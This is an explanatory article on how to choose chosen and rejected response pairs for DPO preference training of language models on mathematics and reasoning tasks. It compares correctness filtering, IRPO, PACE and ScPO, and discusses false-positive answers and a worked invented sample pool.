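# How to choose preference pairs for training language models, beyond checking the answer

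## How preference training learns from a chosen and a rejected response

Preference training adjusts a language model after its main training. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The method developed around conversation, where people read two replies and said which they preferred. For problems with a known answer, such as school mathematics, a program can do the marking instead. It compares each response's final answer with the known correct one, called the gold answer, then marks a right response as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. This rule, called correctness filtering, is the usual one for reasoning tasks.

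If a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right three times, correctness filtering allows fifteen pairs and gives no way to choose among them. It also doesn't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess, and it needs a gold answer, which many problems lack. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that add to correctness filtering or replace it. Some count how many sampled responses agree. Others use the probabilities the model gives to its own tokens, its confidence in its final answer, the distance between the two responses, or a judge's opinion of the reasoning. The pairs these rules select are all used with much the same training loss, and how that loss uses a pair largely determines what makes a pair useful.

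### From tokens to a sample pool

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes how repeating this prediction produces a response one token at a time. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

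$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. The product shrinks fast as responses get longer, and for 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each, it is less than one in a billion. Training code therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

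On reasoning tasks, most of the response is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps the model writes before its final answer. These steps are harder to check than the final answer, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) assumes a correctness check for only the answer.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same response to a problem. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the response usually differs between attempts. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens come up more often. The responses drawn for one problem form its sample pool. Pang and colleagues drew 30 per problem and raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in later rounds of training, hoping the improved model would still make enough mistakes to supply rejected responses.

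The pool of responses below is invented, and small enough that the selection rules can be applied by hand. The gold answer is 24. A response's vote share is the fraction of the pool that gives the same final answer, and its answer confidence is the mean probability the model assigns to the tokens of that answer.

| Response | Final answer | Correct? | Vote share of that answer | Answer confidence |
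|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 24 | yes | 0.375 | 0.95 |
| r2 | 24 | yes | 0.375 | 0.80 |
| r3 | 24 | yes | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| r4 | 30 | no | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| r5 | 30 | no | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| r6 | 30 | no | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| r7 | 30 | no | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| r8 | 18 | no | 0.125 | 0.40 |

The most common answer in this pool is wrong, and so is r4, the response with the highest confidence. A majority-vote rule would take its chosen responses from r4 through r7, all of which correctness filtering rejects.

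### The DPO loss

In the older method of training on comparisons, developers first built a separate reward model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss, known as DPO.

They started from the same goal as the older method, which was to find a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward $R(x,y)$ while staying close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

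$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution $\pi^{*}$. Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. Solving that expression for the reward gives

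$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the probability that one response beats another at $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss that needs no reward model:

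$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_c)-\ell(y_r)\,]\big),\qquad \ell(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training averages it over all pairs. The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$ (many papers write $y_w$ and $y_l$, for winner and loser). The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reference model is usually a copy of the same model from before training. The difference of logarithms $\ell(y)$ is called the log-ratio because it equals the logarithm of a ratio. It is positive if the response is more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

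Suppose r1 is the chosen response, r4 is the rejected one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Partway through training, the log-ratio of r1 is +2, so the model gives it about 7.4 times its original probability. The log-ratio of r4 is −3, so its probability has fallen to about a twentieth of its original value. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before the first update, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

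The gradient, the direction and size of the next update, shows what the pair still contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\nabla_\theta\big[\ell(y_c)-\ell(y_r)\big]$$

Training steps against this gradient, which widens the difference in the bracket by pushing the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ scales the push. It starts at 0.5, is about 0.38 in the worked case, and falls to about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate. A larger $\beta$ weakens the push after a smaller move away from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, for example, the same two log-ratios give a margin of 2.5 and a factor of 0.08.

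The factor is largest when the model's probabilities have moved against the label, and a false label can cause this as easily as a real mistake by the model. At a margin of −0.5 the factor is 0.62, whether the label is right or not. The loss cannot detect that r1 reached 24 through two errors that cancelled out, so the rule that picks the pair has to catch such cases.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If both responses begin with the same tokens, those tokens cancel, so the pair trains the model only from the point where the responses differ. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3. This is why the chosen response can itself become less likely during training, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 6*.

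### The NLL term

A common remedy adds a second loss that acts on the chosen response alone. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, the quantity that ordinary supervised training minimizes. Pang and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

where $|y_c|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. They settled on $\alpha$ = 1 with $\beta$ = 0.1 for grade-school mathematics, and found the term crucial to their results.

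How strongly the NLL term pulls depends on whether it is divided by the length of the response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, add up the coefficients on the chosen response without this division and get $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})+\alpha$. With the usual settings, the NLL part is at least ten times the DPO part, and its share grows as the margin widens, because the DPO part shrinks while $\alpha$ stays constant. They warn that training can then move the model far from the reference model. With the division, a chosen response of 200 tokens has an NLL coefficient of 1/200, or 0.005, against 0.038 from DPO in the worked case. The same $\alpha$ can therefore produce a dominant pull or a slight one, and readers can't tell which from a paper that reports only $\alpha$.

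### Eligibility, pairing and weight

Papers tend to present a selection rule as one thing, but it usually merges three decisions:

- which responses are eligible to serve as chosen or as rejected
- which two eligible responses make up a pair
- how much the pair counts, through a pair weight that multiplies its loss

In *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose preference pairs. They drew four responses to each prompt and had another model score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They kept a prompt only if its best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than its worst. They then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and dropped the pair if one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. They describe no separate pair weights, but when scores tied, one chosen response could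 be paired with two rejected ones, so some prompts appeared in the data twice.

Repetition of that kind acts as a weight. In the invented pool, correctness filtering makes r1 to r3 eligible as chosen and r4 to r8 as rejected. Using all fifteen pairs puts every correct response into five pairs and every wrong one into three. Pairing only the most confident response on each side leaves a single pair, r1 against r4, and the other six responses are unused. The two schemes distribute the training signal very differently, even though neither sets explicit weights. An explicit pair weight applies on top of both the pair selection and DPO's own factor. In the worked case, a weight of 0.5 halves the push from 0.38 to 0.19.

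Dropping a pair is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a strong model to write both responses in each pair for a small model to train on. It scored each pair by how much more likely the small model rated the flawed response to be correct than the other response, and kept only the pairs that scored above a set threshold. Keeping every pair and increasing its weight with the same score might give different results. An experiment that changes the score, the pairing and the weight together cannot show which of them produced the gain.

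### Offline training, iterative training and reinforcement learning

In offline training, developers build the pairs once and train on that fixed set. In iterative training, they build new pairs each round from the current model's answers to the problems, then train on those pairs to produce the next round's model. Pang and colleagues ran four such rounds with about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in each. At the start of each round, they reset the reference model to the current model, as did Li and colleagues.

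The difference matters because a fixed set records mistakes that the model made before training, some of which it no longer makes. Pang and colleagues tested whether adding data could match the gain from refreshing the pairs. Training on twice as many pairs in a single round gave 74.8% on their test of grade-school problems, while two rounds gave 78.0%. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares fixed and refreshed responses directly, and on mathematics every variant that refreshed them during training beat offline DPO by a wide margin. Refreshing also affects selection rules, because votes, confidences and token probabilities all come from the model and so change every round in iterative training. A rule that works on the first pool may later be applied to quite different pools.

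By 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had replaced pair-based training as the main way to build reasoning models. In RLVR, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the result is the reward. Lambert dates DPO's dominance among open models to 2024, the rise of RLVR to 2025 and training for multi-step agents to 2026, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant approach for reasoning models. Preference pairs are now mostly used in an earlier stage. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, ran two DPO stages to prepare a large model for reinforcement learning. On held-out tasks such as summarization, the best of several sampled responses scored higher after DPO than before, at every number of samples they tried. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, found their model strong enough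 at mathematics after DPO that they limited the reinforcement learning stage to instruction following. The developers of LLM-jp-4 used no reinforcement learning. Direct comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a small model scored 40.6 after DPO and 34.8 after GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, but GRPO had one round on 7,500 fairly easy problems while DPO had 40,000 of mixed difficulty. The researchers do not claim that this result shows DPO beats fully tuned reinforcement learning.

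### Test sets and accuracy measures

Most of the experiments on pair selection report results on a handful of older test sets:

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, about 7,500 for training and 1,319 for testing.
- MATH contains problems from high-school competitions, and MATH-500 is a subset of 500 of its test problems.
- OlympiadBench contains problems at the level of international science olympiads.
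- AMC23 contains a few dozen problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, so a single problem can move the score by a couple of points.
- ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles, in which a list of clues fixes who lives in which house and owns what.

The best current models score so high on these sets that the sets no longer measure their progress well. In Chen and colleagues' comparison from the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98.7% on mathematics. Much smaller models also score highly. Liu and colleagues found that Instella-MoE, which uses only 2.8 billion parameters for each token, scored about 95% on MATH before its preference training began. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), a model scored 94.0% on GSM8K with no further training, 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after GRPO, differences too small to rank the methods. Researchers still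 use the harder sets for small models. For example, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Gains on these sets are therefore mostly evidence about small or older models, which still had room to improve.

Two measures of accuracy recur. Greedy accuracy is the share of test problems that the model solves with its single greedy response. Majority-vote accuracy is the share it solves when its answer is the most frequent one among several samples, and Maj@8 is this measure with eight samples. The two can differ widely. Before any preference training, the model that Pang and colleagues used (Llama-2-70B-Chat) scored 55.6% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 70.7% with a vote over 32 samples. Some papers use the label Pass@1 for greedy accuracy, while others, such as *GRPO-VPS* (2026),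 use it for an average over several runs. On the invented pool, average accuracy is three in eight, or 37.5%, but majority-vote accuracy is zero because the most frequent answer, 30, is wrong.

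## Choosing pairs by the correctness of the final answer

The best-known use of correctness filtering is Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, or IRPO, the method of Pang and colleagues. It needs a model that can already follow instructions, a set of problems, and a gold answer to each. One round goes as follows:

1. The current model writes several responses to every problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
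2. A program checks the final answers against the gold answer and splits the responses into a list of winners and a list of losers.
3. The program walks down both lists together, pairing the first winner with the first loser, the second with the second, and so on. When one list runs out, it starts again from the top of that list, until the problem has supplied a fixed number of pairs. If either list is empty, the problem supplies none.
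4. DPO with the NLL term trains the model on the pairs.

The trained model then writes the responses for the next round.

In the invented pool, the winners are r1 to r3 and the losers are r4 to r8. The walk gives r1–r4, r2–r5, r3–r6, r1–r7, r2–r8, then r3–r4, and so on. If it stops at ten pairs, as it did on GSM8K, r1 appears four times, r2 and r3 three times each, and every loser twice. The pairings and counts depend on the order of the lists, which is unrelated to how good the responses are.

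On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues also included the dataset's human-written solutions among the winners, so that problems the model never solved could still yield pairs. They had no such solutions for ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, so training questions the model never got right yielded no pairs.

### The results of IRPO and the part played by the NLL term

The model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, and the figures below, now mainly of historical interest, are its greedy accuracy in percent.

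| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Supervised training on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| One round of DPO without the NLL term | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| IRPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| IRPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| IRPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| IRPO, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Most of the gain came in the first round. On GSM8K, the four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Pang and colleagues took this as a sign that improvement has an upper limit when every round reuses the same problems.

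Plain DPO, trained on the same pairs as IRPO's first round, reached 61.8% on GSM8K, compared with IRPO's 73.1%, and did not improve the model on MATH. Pang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the responses during training and found that plain DPO made the chosen responses on GSM8K less likely, although their margin over the rejected ones kept growing. Supervised training on the chosen responses raised the probability of the rejected responses almost as much as that of the chosen ones, even though the rejected responses were not in the training data. Only IRPO's combined loss made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

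*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) later reported the same behavior. Late in DPO training, the log-ratio of the chosen responses stopped growing while that of the rejected ones fell steeply. The paper concludes that plain DPO is unsuitable for reasoning, where a correct response has to become likely, not just likelier than a wrong one. That is too strong as a general rule, because several of the experiments below found gains with plain DPO on newer models. The NLL term was crucial for Llama-2 on these pairs, but how much other models need it is an open question.

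### What the label leaves open

In the invented pool, correctness filtering treats the pair (r1, r4) the same as (r3, r8), even though the model's confidence is very high for both responses in the first pair and low for both in the second.

The label also applies to the whole response, although most responses mix good and bad steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured this by splitting 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model into steps and having each step judged separately. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in responses with a right final answer, and 49.9% were right in responses with a wrong one. DPO cancels only the tokens that two responses share at the start, so if the rejected response words a sound step differently, training lowers the probability of that step along with the mistake that follows it.

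Chia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Paths Optimization*, tried to repair this while still using the gold answer as the only source of labels. They took a solution that reached the gold answer and, from each of its steps, sampled continuations until they had one that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong one. They trained on those two continuations and left the shared steps before them out of the loss, so each label applied to a smaller piece of text than a whole solution. This beat the best of the competing methods, which included whole-response DPO, by up to 3.1% on GSM8K but by at most 0.9% on MATH.

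### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A more serious problem is the false positive, a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives a simple example. Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago, and the question is how many hours of reading remain. The response subtracts in the wrong order, gets a speed of −30 pages an hour, drops the minus sign without explanation and arrives at the correct answer of 4 hours. *Mining or Synthesis?* gives a stranger example, where the gold answer is √2 + 1. The response degenerates into strings of unrelated words and then ends with 2.414, which the answer checker accepted. Filtering by correctness would allow either response to be used as the chosen response in a preference pair.

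Such responses are much more common on harder problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) put the rate at about 8% of right answers on MATH, but 30% at the hardest level. For *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators looked for the first wrong step in solutions by a range of models. They found an error in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. Wang, Yang and colleagues found the same rise with difficulty in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They also found that a general model with 70 billion parameters had a higher rate on competition problems than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion, mainly because the general model skipped steps and made logical errors.

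Two results, however, suggest that right answers rarely come from bad reasoning. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that only 66 of 996 right answers (6.6%) had very low scores for their reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, for every model tested, the answer and the reasoning were almost always either both right or both wrong. Its explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one.

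Some of this conflict comes from definitions. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore slips that do not affect the answer, while other studies count them, and a very low score is a stricter criterion for flawed reasoning than a single wrong step. The results also depend on the judge. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, mathematicians rejected 28% of a sample of right-answer responses to easier problems, but two language models acting as judges rejected only 11.8% and 6.7% of similar samples. The choice of judge can't fully explain the low figure on MATH-500, because the judge there was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed well with human experts on this task in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). MATH-500 may be easy enough for recent models that they rarely need luck to reach the right answer.

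An experiment by Mang and colleagues seems to weaken the claim that bad reasoning rarely finds the right answer. They made a small model answer problems without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test set, even though most were competition problems with a wide range of possible answers. Where the model's written solution had jumped to the right answer with no derivation, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for other kinds of false positive. They suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers before any of this training, which would let it produce them without sound reasoning, though they note that the evidence is only a correlation.

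They also gave leading models of 2025 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, but 4 of those answers were false positives. o4-mini answered 25 correctly, but 12 were false positives. The problems were selected to provoke this fault, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary problems, but stronger models clearly have it too.

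### Three premises behind a finer rule

None of this yet shows that anyone should replace correctness filtering. The case for a finer rule needs three premises:

- **The label is coarse.** Responses with the same label differ in ways that matter to a reader, such as whether the reasoning is sound.
- **The differences affect learning.** A model trained on the better pairs ends up better than one trained on the rest.
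- **A usable score exists.** Something that developers can compute for every response tracks those differences well enough to choose pairs by.

Coarseness only takes inspection of responses to establish, and the step counts and false-positive rates establish it, at least for hard problems.

Testing whether the differences affect learning requires a training experiment that keeps the final answers fixed and varies only what the label ignores. Mang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but with reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. They rewarded one model for right answers and another according to how well its reasoning met a list of criteria for each problem, and kept everything else the same. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning raised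 the share of problems solved from 26.7% to 62.6% and reduced unexplained jumps to the right answer by 71%. However, the grader had learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the one being trained, and Mang and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the stronger model.

The evidence on preference pairs is thinner. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs from one set of 3,500 problems in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. A model that started at about 71.1% on mathematics rose to 73.0% with the usual right-over-wrong pairs and to 71.9% with the worst combination, in which both answers were wrong. Even pairs that preferred the wrong answer to the right one improved the model. Lee and colleagues infer that correctness contributes but does not dominate, which would leave room for other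 properties of the pair to matter. But the usual pairs added only 1.9 points, and 1.1 of those depended on the combination of answers, which is a fairly large share for correctness on a model with so little left to gain.

IRPO's results on ARC-Challenge are also evidence against a large effect. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so the chosen responses must have included many lucky ones. Accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, and Pang and colleagues say the method seems robust to this noise. Nobody has shown how much more accuracy would have risen without the lucky responses.

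A score is useful only if training on the pairs it selects works better than training on randomly chosen ones. To test this, developers can train one model on right-over-wrong pairs drawn at random and another on the same number of pairs selected with the score, using the same pool and the same loss for both. A score can detect bad reasoning well and still fail this test, for example because it mostly discards problems that the model needed to practice on.

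### How far random right-over-wrong pairs go

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They drew eight responses to each MATH training problem from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and built four sets of pairs. For the simplest set, they paired a right response with a wrong one at random. For two others, they ignored the gold answer and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. One of these sets used a reward model that scores the response as a whole, and the other used one that scores every step and uses the lowest step score. For the last set, they used the step scores again but also included, as rejected responses, wrong ones that the reward model had overrated. They then trained with one round of plain DPO.

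| Pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Random right over random wrong | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Whole-response reward model | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| Step reward model | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| Step reward model plus overrated wrong responses | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, training on random pairs that prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one raised greedy accuracy, averaged over four mathematics test sets, by 6.3 points. The best set of pairs raised it by 7.3 points. Choosing pairs by reward-model scores alone did slightly worse than choosing them by the gold answer, and the best set used both. This weakens the case for a finer rule, since it leaves only about one point to gain.

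On MATH-500, training on the random pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's greedy accuracy from 64.2% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight samples barely changed (87.8% before, 87.6% after). Training seems mostly to have made the model give as its first answer the correct answers it could already find in a few tries. A coarse label may be enough for that. Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved with any of the sets of pairs, so the choice of model made far more difference than the choice of pairs.

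Tu and colleagues then trained a mathematics version of Qwen for six rounds on right-over-wrong pairs, using about 8,000 problems and a single GPU. The model averaged 48.2% on five harder test sets. Two models trained from the same starting point with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards scored 48.8% and 47.7%.

### Whether drawing more responses brings in more lucky ones

If a model rarely solves a problem, the obvious way to get a chosen response is to keep sampling. The argument in *Mining or Synthesis?* is that this fills the training data with false positives. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model solves a problem soundly, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that an unsound response still matches the gold answer. A response then passes the check with probability $\rho$, and the share of passing responses that are false positives is $\Psi$:

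$$\rho=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \Psi=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\rho}$$

The number of samples, $N$, appears in neither formula. Drawing more responses to a problem doesn't make any one of them less sound, but it does change which problems get into the data. A problem with a pass rate of 1 in 16 produces a passing response about 12% of the time with two samples, but 64% of the time with sixteen. Passing responses to such problems are also the least trustworthy. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, false positives make up about 9% of passing responses at a pass rate of 3 in 8, 37% at 1 in 8, and 79% at 1 in 16.

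The real $\varepsilon$ surely varies between problems, as the researchers acknowledge, so they also checked the prediction by hand. They grouped problems by how many samples Qwen3-8B needed to produce both a right and a wrong answer. Three mathematicians then examined 100 right-answer responses from each group without knowing which group they came from. The false-positive rate was 28% where two samples were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. With only 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the overall rise is hard to dismiss. The 2022 study found something similar at a larger scale. Among problems that a model got right only once in 256 samples, about 30% of those right answers were false positives.

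IRPO's pairing makes this worse because it gives the most weight to the responses most likely to be correct by luck. If a model answers an ARC question correctly once in 30 samples, IRPO reuses that response as the winner in every pair for the question.

PACE, the method proposed in *Mining or Synthesis?*, draws only two responses per problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they make an ordinary pair. If both are right, PACE skips the problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of its failed attempts and the gold answer, and asks for a correct solution. Because a model given the answer can invent steps to fit it, PACE then deletes the final answer from the new solution and has the model complete it greedily from the reasoning alone. If the model reaches the gold answer again, the corrected solution becomes the chosen response and the failed attempt becomes the rejected one.

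The researchers ran four rounds of plain DPO to compare PACE with pairs made of a correct answer (preferred) and an incorrect one (rejected), taken from 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics test sets.

| Model | Before | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
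| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

PACE does about as well as using sixteen samples and takes between a fifth and a quarter of the processing time, which is a good reason to use it. Its advantage in accuracy is small. On Llama it leads two-sample pairs by 0.5 points, about as much as each method's results varied between random seeds. The check on the corrected solutions seems essential, because without it PACE scored 21.0, below plain two-sample pairs.

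The experiments give less support to the idea that false positives cause the harm. Llama was the only model on which sixteen samples gave lower accuracy than two. When the researchers trained Llama on 5,000 pairs in every case, the four sample sizes all scored 21.3 or 21.4, and PACE scored 21.9. So with the number of pairs held equal, pairs from the larger pools were no worse, even with lucky answers included. On Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model, used without extended reasoning, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7 with two samples to 36.3 with sixteen, and PACE reached 34.1.

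A test with deliberately false labels is just as hard to interpret. The researchers replaced 20% of the gold answers with 0. With sixteen samples, the model found a response matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two samples and 4.9% with PACE. After four rounds, PACE scored 20.4 and the sixteen-sample model 19.1, while the two-sample model fell to 12.7 even though it had rarely matched the false answers. The researchers attribute this drop to a shortage of useful pairs. If so, having enough pairs on hard problems can matter more than keeping out lucky answers.

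### The plain rule in 2026

Developers still choose pairs by correctness alone, including outside mathematics. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch another AI system operate a phone and judge whether each tap or swipe was a valid step toward the user's goal. The model writes down what should have been true before and after the action, explains what it sees in the screenshots, and then answers yes or no. In the last stage of training, Guo and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of the model's own responses, with a correct verdict as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. They state that they did not consider the quality of the explanation when choosing pairs. The finished model judged 82% of 1,082 test actions correctly, more than any model they compared it with, including GPT-5.2. However, because there are only two possible verdicts, a response with a worthless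 explanation can still reach the right one about half the time.

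## Choosing pairs by how many sampled answers agree

Correctness filtering needs a gold answer for every problem. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gold answer with a vote among the model's own responses. Its method, ScPO, takes the chosen response from those with the most common final answer and the rejected response from those with the least common. The idea comes from majority voting at test time, which is usually more accurate than a single response. ScPO assumes a model's mistakes are mostly random, so wrong responses scatter over many answers while right ones agree. The assumption fails when many responses make the same mistake, as they do in the invented pool.

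### How ScPO builds and weights a pair

For each problem, the current model writes $k$ responses. The vote count of a response $y$ is the number of responses in the pool that have the same final answer, including $y$ itself:

$$V(y)=\sum_{m=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{ans}(y_m)=\text{ans}(y)\big]$$

Here $\text{ans}(y)$ is the final answer that a program extracts from $y$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing the count by $k$ gives the vote share.

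The chosen response $y_c$ has the highest count and the rejected response $y_r$ the lowest. Several responses usually share the winning answer, and ScPO picks one of them at random, regardless of its reasoning. It keeps the pair only if $V(y_c)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. On GSM8K and MATH, Prasad and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem and set $\tau$ to 0.5$k$ in the first round. Training made the responses agree more often, so they raised $\tau$ to 0.7$k$ on GSM8K and 0.6$k$ on MATH for the second round.

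Each pair gets a weight equal to its lead in the vote:

$$w=\frac{V(y_c)-V(y_r)}{k}$$

The loss is IRPO's loss multiplied by this weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}}=w\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}\right)$$

The weight scales the DPO and NLL terms equally, so it changes how much a pair counts but not the balance between them. Prasad and colleagues used $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, and they reset the reference model each round, as in IRPO.

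Because the method needs no gold answers, it also allows training on problems written by a model. Prasad and colleagues showed a language model four problems from the training set and asked for a similar one. Some of the new problems had no sensible answer, but the threshold removes most of these because responses to them rarely agree.

A semi-supervised variant trains on problems with and without gold answers. If a problem has a gold answer, the variant selects the pair by correctness and gives it a weight of 1. Otherwise, it uses the vote and the vote-based weight. If every problem has a gold answer, the variant is the same as IRPO. *CoAct* (2026) also combines votes with outside labels, but only sends selected pairs to an outside labeler. These are the pairs with the weakest agreement and some with strong agreement, because responses can agree on a wrong answer.

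### The vote on the invented pool

In the invented pool, the answer 30 gets four votes, 24 gets three and 18 gets one. The first-round threshold for eight responses is four votes, so 30 just qualifies. ScPO draws its chosen response from r4 to r7 and takes r8 as the rejected one, so both answers in the pair are wrong. The pair's weight is (4 − 1)/8, or 0.375, which reduces the push at the start of training from 0.5 to about 0.19.

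The three correct responses are neither chosen nor rejected. The pair doesn't reinforce them, but it doesn't directly push them down either, because ScPO rejects only the rarest answer. Under either of the second-round thresholds, four votes would be too few, so the problem would supply no pair.

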